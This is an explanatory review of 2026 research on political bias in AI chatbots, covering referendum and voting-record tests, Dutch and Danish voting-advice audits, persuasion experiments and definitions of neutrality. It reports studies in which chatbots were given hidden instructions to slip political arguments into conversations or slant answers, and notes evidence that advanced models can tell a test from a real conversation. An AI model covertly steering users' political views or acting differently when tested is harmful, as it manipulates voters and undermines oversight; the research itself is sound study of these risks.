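Swiss citizens vote on federal referendums several times a year, which makes it possible to compare models' abstract opinions with their concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares 66 models' answers to the questionnaire from Smartvote, a voting advice application, with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. It then has nine leading models vote on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the official booklets that voters receive. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of this test, which left eight models to analyse.

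On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's position and a model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed more with the centrist Die Mitte than with any other party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it would favour in the referendums.

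Some of the difference comes from scoring. Smartvote has four possible answers, so a model that answers "rather yes" where a politician answers "yes" still gets 94% agreement on that question. A referendum has only "yes" and "no", so any disagreement counts in full. This affects how much agreement each party lost, but it doesn't readily explain why agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and by only 6 with the centre-right FDP.

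A bigger worry is that the referendum results may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. The model voted with the Swiss majority in 97.9% of the referendums, and in 92.3% of those in which the winning side got 55% or less. A model working only from the booklet would probably not match so many close results. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that reproduces past results will look centrist. Testing models on new referendums, with results that are not in any training data, would show whether the centrist lean comes from memorised results.

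Two models rarely voted yes, a habit that would distort their placement on a left–right scale. Grok 4.20 voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums, and Mistral Large in 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% where yes was the conservative one. It would therefore look conservative on a questionnaire full of progressive proposals and progressive on one full of conservative proposals.

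However, models aren't always centrist on concrete decisions. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties, especially radical-right ones such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox.

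These were old or small models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, so the results may not hold for current ones. Agreement rates also depend on how often each party votes in favour. A model that supports nearly every motion will match the parties that do the same, whatever their politics.

Chen and colleagues used the same votes to place the models on an ideological map, relying on political scientists' ratings of the parties to learn how voting records relate to ideology. In the Dutch case, the models landed close to the middle on both economic and cultural issues. They were between about 4 and 6 on the economic scale, which runs from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, and at 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where the progressive parties were at 1 to 2. But a model that votes erratically would also tend to land near the middle, so the map may understate the lean that the agreement rates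 show.

The most telling part of the study needs no comparison with real votes. Chen and colleagues repeated each motion with a different party named as its sponsor and measured the change in support:

change = (% of motions supported with the party named) − (% supported with no party named)

If a model supports 60% of motions when no party is named and 50% when the PVV is named as the sponsor, the change is −10 points. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less supportive when the sponsor was a right-wing party, and several other models showed the same pattern. Since the text of the motion stayed the same, the party's name must have caused the drop. A chatbot whose support depends on the sponsor is responding to more than the policy, though a voter might also be more suspicious of a proposal because of who made it.

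### Writing tasks in the 2026 Swedish election

In October 2026, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) announced the results of a large test before Sweden's parliamentary election. The details are in Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues' *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). The researchers took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice applications, added 10 of their own, and combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or an Instagram caption. They wrote each prompt in neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all.

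Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a scale from 2 (entirely supportive) to −2 (entirely opposed), with 0 for neutral or balanced text. A model's position on an issue is the average score of its texts for the neutral prompts. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged 0.83.

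Grok's answers differed most from the others' on migration, crime and gender. They favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, with a score of 1.22, while the other models averaged almost exactly zero. They also gave more support to banning burqas in public, deporting foreign nationals for minor offences and imprisoning children. ChatGPT's model stood out for writing mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with 9 for Grok.

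No model was statistically significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but the conservative Moderates were practically as close to Grok. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers.

The distance measure also limits what this result can show. The parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2, but never 0. A model that wrote neutral text on every issue would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, even if it agreed with that party on nothing. This may be part of why the Social Democrats came first.

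Models also tend to agree with a proposal as worded. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals in the neutral version. One of the paper's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites a case in favour. The five models other than Grok leaned towards introducing a third legal gender and towards repealing the law on changing legal gender (average score 0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal, so a tendency to agree can't fully explain its conservative answers on gender.

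The researchers had prepared 540 texts for people to check but had not finished that work, so the scores still depend on one AI classifier.

Other tests from 2026 gave different results for the same companies' models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok leaned left more often than not. But Grok's biased answers leaned mostly right when Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

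Answer length could explain part of the difference between the two tests' results for ChatGPT. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, whereas the Swedish study allowed several hundred. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, although Gemini usually included one. The tests also differed in country, language and model version. Grok's results probably depend heavily on the choice of issues, since a test with many questions on migration and gender would reveal its conservative positions and a test on healthcare might not.

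### When a lean becomes an error

None of these tests can show that a model is wrong about the facts, but *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested for factual mistakes. The study started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raised or lowered another in a particular setting. For 1,056 of them, people who favour government intervention and people who favour free markets would expect different results. AI models labelled these expectations without seeing the findings, and two economics professors accepted more than 93% of the labels they checked.

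Of the 878 cases where the published result matched one of the two expectations, 507 matched the interventionist one and 371 the market one. The researchers gave 20 models the setting of each case and asked them to predict the result. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence supported the interventionist view and 59.8% when it supported the market view. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the interventionist cases. The gap was largest in healthcare, at about 20 percentage points, and was close to zero in trade.

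Guessing could produce much of this apparent left-wing error. Suppose a model knew no economics and picked the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, which is how often that answer was correct in these 878 cases. It would be right in 57.7% of the interventionist cases and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of 15.4 points. Lee and colleagues still found a gap of 9.5 points after matching the two groups for difficulty, but matching doesn't remove this problem, because such a model would guess the same way in the matched cases.

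The direction of the mistakes is more informative. Lee and colleagues define a bias score as

bias = 100 × (interventionist errors − market errors) / all errors

The guessing model would make about 214 errors in each direction, for a score of zero. Models with private weights, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, averaged 2.3, which means that for every 100 mistakes, only about two more leaned interventionist than leaned towards the market. Models with public weights averaged 7.3, and some had a much clearer slant, such as Qwen 3 8B, at 16.9.

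Newer models did better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the evidence supported the market view. The journals are also an imperfect standard, because economists choose which questions to study and editors choose which results to print. But unlike a test of opinions, this test can detect a political lean in answers to factual questions. A user who asks what a minimum wage did to employment will probably take the answer as a summary of research, and has no reason to discount it as a political view.

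### What a good test must vary

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the user's identity and publishing the size of the resulting shift alongside the baseline score. Two models with the same baseline could treat conservative users very differently. Fu and colleagues' results suggest varying the user's stated opinions separately from identity, since resistance to one cue is a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

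Tests need statements that lean in both political directions, so that a model's habit of saying yes or no cancels out. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how wording affects political answers, used both multiple-choice questions and free text because an agree-or-disagree scale can encourage agreement. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds that even realistic prompts can mislead, because the way researchers construct them affects the stance they measure. It also cites evidence that advanced models can tell a test from a real conversation, which is a reason to make test questions look like ordinary ones.

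A model's answer can depend on the language of the question. Barmettler asked about each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral Large did so only 50% of the time. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, many of them international. Translating the questions changed more answers than reversing them, presenting counterarguments or presenting arguments for both sides. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used.

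When a model's test results differ between languages, the cause can be the model or the translation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the official versions of the Political Compass may not be equally demanding in every language. Testing several translations of the same statement would help. Comparing countries that share a language, as *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests, would also help by separating the effect of the language from that of the country.

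Finally, researchers should test the product that people use. Most researchers send questions directly to the model through a programming interface, which leaves out the chatbot's instructions and its memory of earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton instead had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off, in the last days before the US midterms. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (Democratic) to 3 (Republican) without knowing whether memory was on.

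With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. The analysis is preliminary, but the effect is much smaller than the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel produced with one sentence. Most users' histories probably contain nothing as explicit as a declaration of party loyalty. Some answers changed far more than the average. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, in which ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate.

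## What happens when voters ask a chatbot for advice?

Whether a chatbot leans left or has no political opinions, it could match voters to parties well or badly. Testing how well it matches them requires voters whose best match is already known. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran such a test shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election.

### The Dutch test

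The authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It invented 1,500 voters and asked the chatbots which three parties best matched each voter's policy preferences, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It then compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch voting advice applications.

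The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025) reports that four chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. The parties were Geert Wilders' far-right PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

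Those shares are surprising because the authority used the same number of invented, typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to Euronews's *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). There were 15 such parties, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). A perfect matcher would therefore have put the two favourites first in about 2 of every 15 cases, or 13%.

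The chatbots put the centre-left D66 and the centre-right VVD first much less often. They almost never put the Christian democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the SGP or DENK first, even when a voter's views matched the party's exactly. The 56% figure covers only first places, so some voters may have found a better match in second or third place.

This pattern is the "vacuum cleaner effect", in which chatbots recommend one party on each side to most of the voters in that part of the political spectrum. Suppose Anna responds to 30 policy statements, and her answers match the CDA's positions on 27 of them and the PVV's on 16. A voting advice application that counts matches would rank the CDA first, with 90% to the PVV's 53%. A chatbot places her on the right because she wants stricter asylum rules and more police, and recommends the PVV regardless of the 14 statements on which she disagrees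 with it.

The chatbots made the same error on the left, recommending GroenLinks-PvdA to voters who were closer to smaller parties. The PVV gained more from these errors than GroenLinks-PvdA did, so "left bias" doesn't describe them. A model that picks left-wing answers on a questionnaire can still recommend a far-right party to a conservative, because it can match a voter to a party without giving the same answers as that voter.

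Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a party on the voter's side of the spectrum may simply be a safe choice for a system that predicts likely words. He added that chatbots can fail to distinguish parties that agree on most issues. The two favourites were also the parties forecasters expected to win the most seats, so they probably appeared often in the news.

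But fame can't be the whole explanation. The chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. And IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a Dutch radio station's test of four chatbots in which ChatGPT recommended D66 because the party had recently been in government, a reason unrelated to the voter's own views.

### Why a user can check one match and not the other

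A voting advice application has three parts: a list of statements, each party's position on them, and a rule for comparing those positions with the user's answers. Anyone who has all three can repeat the calculation. If Anna doubts that the CDA is her best match, she can compare her answers with the party's on all 30 statements and find the 3 on which they differ. The CDA can also check the positions listed for it and ask for a correction if one is wrong.

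Anna can't do this with a chatbot. She can ask it why it chose the PVV, but it generates its explanation the same way it generated the recommendation, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice. She doesn't know which issues counted, how much, or where the model got the parties' positions. Van der Burgt says that neither the authority nor the public nor journalists can work out exactly why a chatbot gives a certain answer.

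Outsiders can still test chatbots in bulk, as the authority did. Such tests can show that a chatbot recommends the PVV far too often, but not whether the PVV is the wrong party for a particular voter.

A method that people can check may still not be neutral. Someone has to choose the 30 statements, and a list with ten statements on immigration will sort voters differently from a list with two. The authority used the voting advice applications as its standard, so its results depend partly on their designers' choices. Users can also misunderstand the statements, and then even a transparent calculation can give them a poor match. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who meet unfamiliar concepts in Germany's 38-question Wahl-O-Mat end up clicking at random.

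Chatbots can help with this problem, and some developers have combined the two approaches. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains the terms in a voting advice application, using answers researchers wrote in advance. In Germany, Michel Schimpf's team built Wahl.Chat, which relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party hasn't addressed a point. These tools leave the matching to a fixed rule or to the voter.

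Using AI to build the questionnaire itself is riskier. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), a memo from the Dutch interior ministry, describes local news reports about AI-generated voting aids for the March 2026 municipal elections. Some of the aids asked about matters that municipal councils don't control, and some listed parties that didn't exist. Most of the coverage focused on keus.nl, whose creator took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws. These tools looked like ordinary voting advice applications, but nobody had properly checked their contents.

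### Repeats in 2026

Developers have since replaced the models that the Dutch authority tested in October 2025, so its percentages don't describe today's chatbots. Similar tests in early 2026 also found uneven recommendations.

The Dutch authority repeated its study before the municipal elections. NL Times reported on 12 March 2026 that the chatbots ignored local parties, which often win a large share of the municipal vote. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post from an encrypted email company, says that the authority tested five chatbots, this time including Claude, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. A party that exists in only one town leaves little text for a model to learn from, so the result supports the view that chatbots favour parties that appear more often in their training data.

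Danish researchers tested models including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral in February and March 2026, around the time of Denmark's general election. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), the models disproportionately often recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

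The Danish results fit the "famous party" explanation less well, because Venstre is one of the country's oldest and best-known parties. They also show why it helps to test opinions and recommendations separately. When asked for their own positions, the same models all came out in the centre or to the left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. Yet one of the parties they recommended too often was Liberal Alliance, which is well to the right. All three neglected parties are right of centre, though, so a left lean may have played some part.

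The researchers gave the models no extra background information, so these results may not hold for chatbots that search the web. Both 2026 tests also predate the newest models.

### How persuasive can a chatbot be?

A bad recommendation affects an election only if voters act on it. The Dutch and Danish tests used invented voters, so they can't show whether real voters would.

In an early study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Although nobody had instructed the models to favour a candidate, the Democrat's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the candidates for several minutes, or from guessing what the researchers expected. The models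 are also long out of date.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model changes people's views when it tries to. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

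| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
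| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

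Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. This is a correlation between group averages, but it suggests that false claims can persuade too. It also makes uneven emphasis more concerning, because a long list of true reasons for one side may have much of the same persuasive effect.

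The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election, but one in the final week might have more. NKO's *Veelstemming*, the report of the Dutch national election study, found that 40% of voters in the October 2025 election chose a party on election day or in the few days before it.

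In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. So the model changed what people did as well as what they said. But giving up part of a small bonus is much easier than abandoning a party, and when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

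### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had to discuss the chosen policy with a persuader. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may never give it a chance to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a company could change users' political views by slipping political arguments into ordinary use.

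They built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers chose universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and personal finances. They then assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

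- The covert group used a chatbot with instructions to argue against the participant's existing view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, covert argument moved 1% of participants and the overt conversation moved 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the covert result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect on the vote could be zero.

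The covert chatbot rarely brought up basic income. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the small effect. If covert argument had no effect on the 40% who never saw it, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. The mentions were brief, and most people who saw any saw only a few. Participants the chatbot steered towards basic income averaged three conversations that mentioned it, and those it steered away averaged fewer than two.

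These results are reassuring about one danger, that a company could quietly work its politics into conversations about other topics. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to persuade openly to have much effect, and regulators and customers would notice that more easily.

These results are less reassuring about voters who ask for advice, because those voters bring up the subject themselves. Another part of the same study is closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Social media isn't a candidate or a party, so the numbers may not carry over to voting. But the result suggests that a hidden slant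 can have a noticeable effect when the user is discussing the subject it concerns.

### What voters learn

Voters can also learn from a chatbot, and some may change their minds because they are better informed. In randomised experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, with a total of 2,858 participants in Britain, people who researched an issue with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search.

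This is compatible with the Dutch results, because Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people learned facts, while the Dutch authority tested whether chatbots could match people to parties. A chatbot may explain asylum policy well and still match a voter to the wrong one of 15 parties. Zhu likewise considers chatbots a potentially useful way to learn about politics, but says that users "should be asking about parties as opposed to receiving recommendations".

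The two aims can also conflict. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the long, detailed answers that people learn from were also the most persuasive, and participants felt they learned more from the full-length AI conversations than from the shortened ones. Feeling informed is a poor guide to whether an answer was fair, since a user can learn several true things from an answer and never find out what it left out.

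### From opinions to votes

None of these experiments recorded a vote in a real election. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies, and Velez and colleagues deliberately chose a policy on which opinions were unsettled. Votes for candidates also depend on party loyalty, trust and habit, so a 21-point shift on basic income doesn't imply an equal shift in a Senate race. Potter and colleagues asked about presidential candidates, but only about voting intentions immediately after the conversation.

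Researchers also paid the participants to have the conversations, whereas other people seek a chatbot's advice on their own initiative. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be undecided and therefore easier to sway, or may already have a favourite and want reassurance. After the conversation, real voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news before they vote, and some will ask a second chatbot.

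The Dutch election can't settle the matter either. D66 came first, partly because it did well among late deciders, according to the NKO. So chatbots didn't swing the election to either of the two parties they favoured, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, but D66 might have won by more if no one had asked a chatbot.

Of the Dutch voters AlgoSoc surveyed, 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice. If 10% of all voters did so, and one in ten of those followed a bad recommendation, about 1% of the votes would move, worth one or two of the 150 seats in parliament. The "one in ten" is a guess, because no study has measured how many people follow such advice. Errors towards the PVV and errors towards GroenLinks-PvdA would partly cancel out in the balance between left and right, but the CDA would lose votes without gaining any in return.

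A better experiment would randomly encourage some voters to consult a chatbot before an election and ask everyone afterwards how they voted. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to rely on what people told them. They would also need a very large sample to detect an effect of one or two percentage points. Testing a deliberately slanted chatbot this way would be harder to justify, since the researchers would be trying to change votes in a real election.

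## Can an AI system be politically neutral?

No AI system can be neutral in every sense, because some definitions of political neutrality conflict with each other. But researchers can state a definition and measure how closely a system meets it. The choice of definition matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic both test their chatbots for political bias, and the US government has asked its suppliers for "ideologically neutral" AI.

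### Is perfect neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, and that fully achieving it wouldn't always be desirable.

Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. A neutral chatbot therefore has values, but it can still be neutral between parties that accept them, just as a referee who believes in fair play can be neutral between two teams. They accept that this narrower neutrality may be possible.

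They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a position too. Suppose one party wants to cut income tax by four percentage points and its rival wants no cut. A chatbot that recommends a cut of two points has taken a third position. This is a good objection to a chatbot that always recommends a compromise, but it has less force against one that explains both proposals and recommends neither.

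Fisher and colleagues argue that holding back isn't neutral either, because inaction favours the stronger side. This is plausible in some cases. If a chatbot won't discuss candidates, a well-known incumbent probably benefits, since voters know less about the challenger. But in a referendum between two well-funded campaigns, it is hard to say which side would gain. The argument shows that equal treatment and equal effects are separate goals. A chatbot could describe two parties' budgets in the same detail, and one party could still lose votes because its figures don't add up.

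Nobody can trace all the effects of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions, so Fisher and colleagues think it is often impossible to tell whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded. But researchers can compare the answers themselves without knowing the effects or intentions, for example by checking whether a model writes equally good speeches for two parties.

The remaining arguments are technical. Training data and human raters introduce biases that developers can't completely remove. A model also chooses its words partly at random, so its slant can vary from one answer to the next. If 5% of its answers lean left and another 5% lean right, it is balanced on average, but one answer in ten is still slanted.

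Together, these arguments rule out perfect neutrality, much as they would for a judge or a newspaper, but they don't show that all systems are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger likewise thinks neutrality towards all cultures and historical eras is practically impossible, but that writers can get close enough for it to be a useful standard.

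Whether an AI system should be neutral is a separate question from whether it can be. The reasons Fisher and colleagues give for neutrality are respect for people's freedom to decide for themselves and the difficulty of knowing which view is best. The objections they note are that some users prefer a chatbot with opinions, that companies have free speech rights, and that including every viewpoint can overwhelm the reader or bring in poor information. The first two objections are reasons to let some chatbots take sides, and the third is a reason for even a neutral chatbot to leave some claims out.

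Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* adds that Europeans already read highly partisan newspapers, and asks why chatbots should meet a stricter standard. One answer is that a newspaper's readers usually know its politics, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tell users that their chatbots are impartial. That is a reason to hold those two companies to a standard of impartiality, but not a reason to require it of a chatbot that openly takes a side.

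### Eight ways to come closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all the systems people use. The table applies each to the question "Is this tax cut good policy?"

| Level | Approximation | Sample answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | "I can't help with that question." | The user learns nothing |
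| One answer | Avoidance | "Income tax is a tax on wages and other earnings." | The reply can frustrate or confuse the user |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | "Supporters expect faster growth. Opponents expect a wider deficit." | Answers get long, and weak arguments can look as good as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | "No. This answer gives the deficit more weight than take-home pay." | A slanted answer can still do harm with a label on it |
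| One system | Uniform neutrality | The same survey of arguments for every user, whatever their politics | Users who want personal advice don't get it |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | "Yes, you would keep more of your pay", to a user who favours low taxes | Users hear their own views repeated |
| One system | System transparency | "No", from a chatbot whose developer has published its left-of-centre test results | Users who know about a lean can still be swayed by it |
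| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | "Yes" from one chatbot, "no" from another, both sides from a third | Users may find the contradictions confusing |

Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Under uniform neutrality, a liberal and a conservative who ask the same question get the same answer. Under reflective neutrality, each gets an answer that matches their own bias, which is hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Reflective neutrality also doesn't make a chatbot's overall output neutral, because if 70% of its users favour a tax cut, it will argue for the cut in 70% of its answers on the subject.

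A technique can be neutral in a single reply but biased across many, as when a chatbot refuses only one party's requests. Avoiding a question can also mislead users. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the chatbot replies with only the current share, the user may take that fact as an endorsement.

Neutrality through diversity requires chatbots with different political leanings, but most current ones lean the same way. Users also need to know what those leanings are. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" listing each system's leanings on several dimensions and the likely sources of its biases, with separate versions for different countries and languages. That could help people who compare several chatbots, but someone who uses only one would still get mostly one side.

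Some questions need none of these techniques. A chatbot should tell people where to vote, for example. Fisher and colleagues also wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, set out several viewpoints on 69% of those questions. The researchers chose which questions deserved a direct answer, and some governments would choose differently. Deciding where balance is appropriate is therefore a political judgement too.

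### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a definition of political neutrality that lets the public judge whether an AI's answer is neutral. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he argues that a neutral chatbot may sometimes change people's minds. A developer could train a model to leave voters' intentions exactly as they were, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone. Stray also argues that accuracy alone does not make an answer neutral, because an answer can deceive people using only true facts.

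Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that an equal percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. He describes it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

Suppose a chatbot could give three answers about the tax cut, and a survey finds that:

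- 70% of the cut's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of answer A;
- 55% of each group approve of answer B;
- 30% of each group approve of answer C.

Average approval can't distinguish A from B, since both average 55%, and equality alone can't distinguish B from C, since neither has a gap between the groups. Maximum equal approval uses both criteria. Under it, B ranks above C because both groups prefer B, and above A because B's gap is zero and A's is 30 points.

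Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the rule formally. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier", P, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

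If 80% of one side and 60% of the other approved of an answer, it would beat B despite the 20-point gap, because the frontier comes first and both sides prefer it to B.

To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted 200 questions from real Reddit posts. They collected five models' ordinary answers and also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 people stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. Ratings ran from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

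| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |

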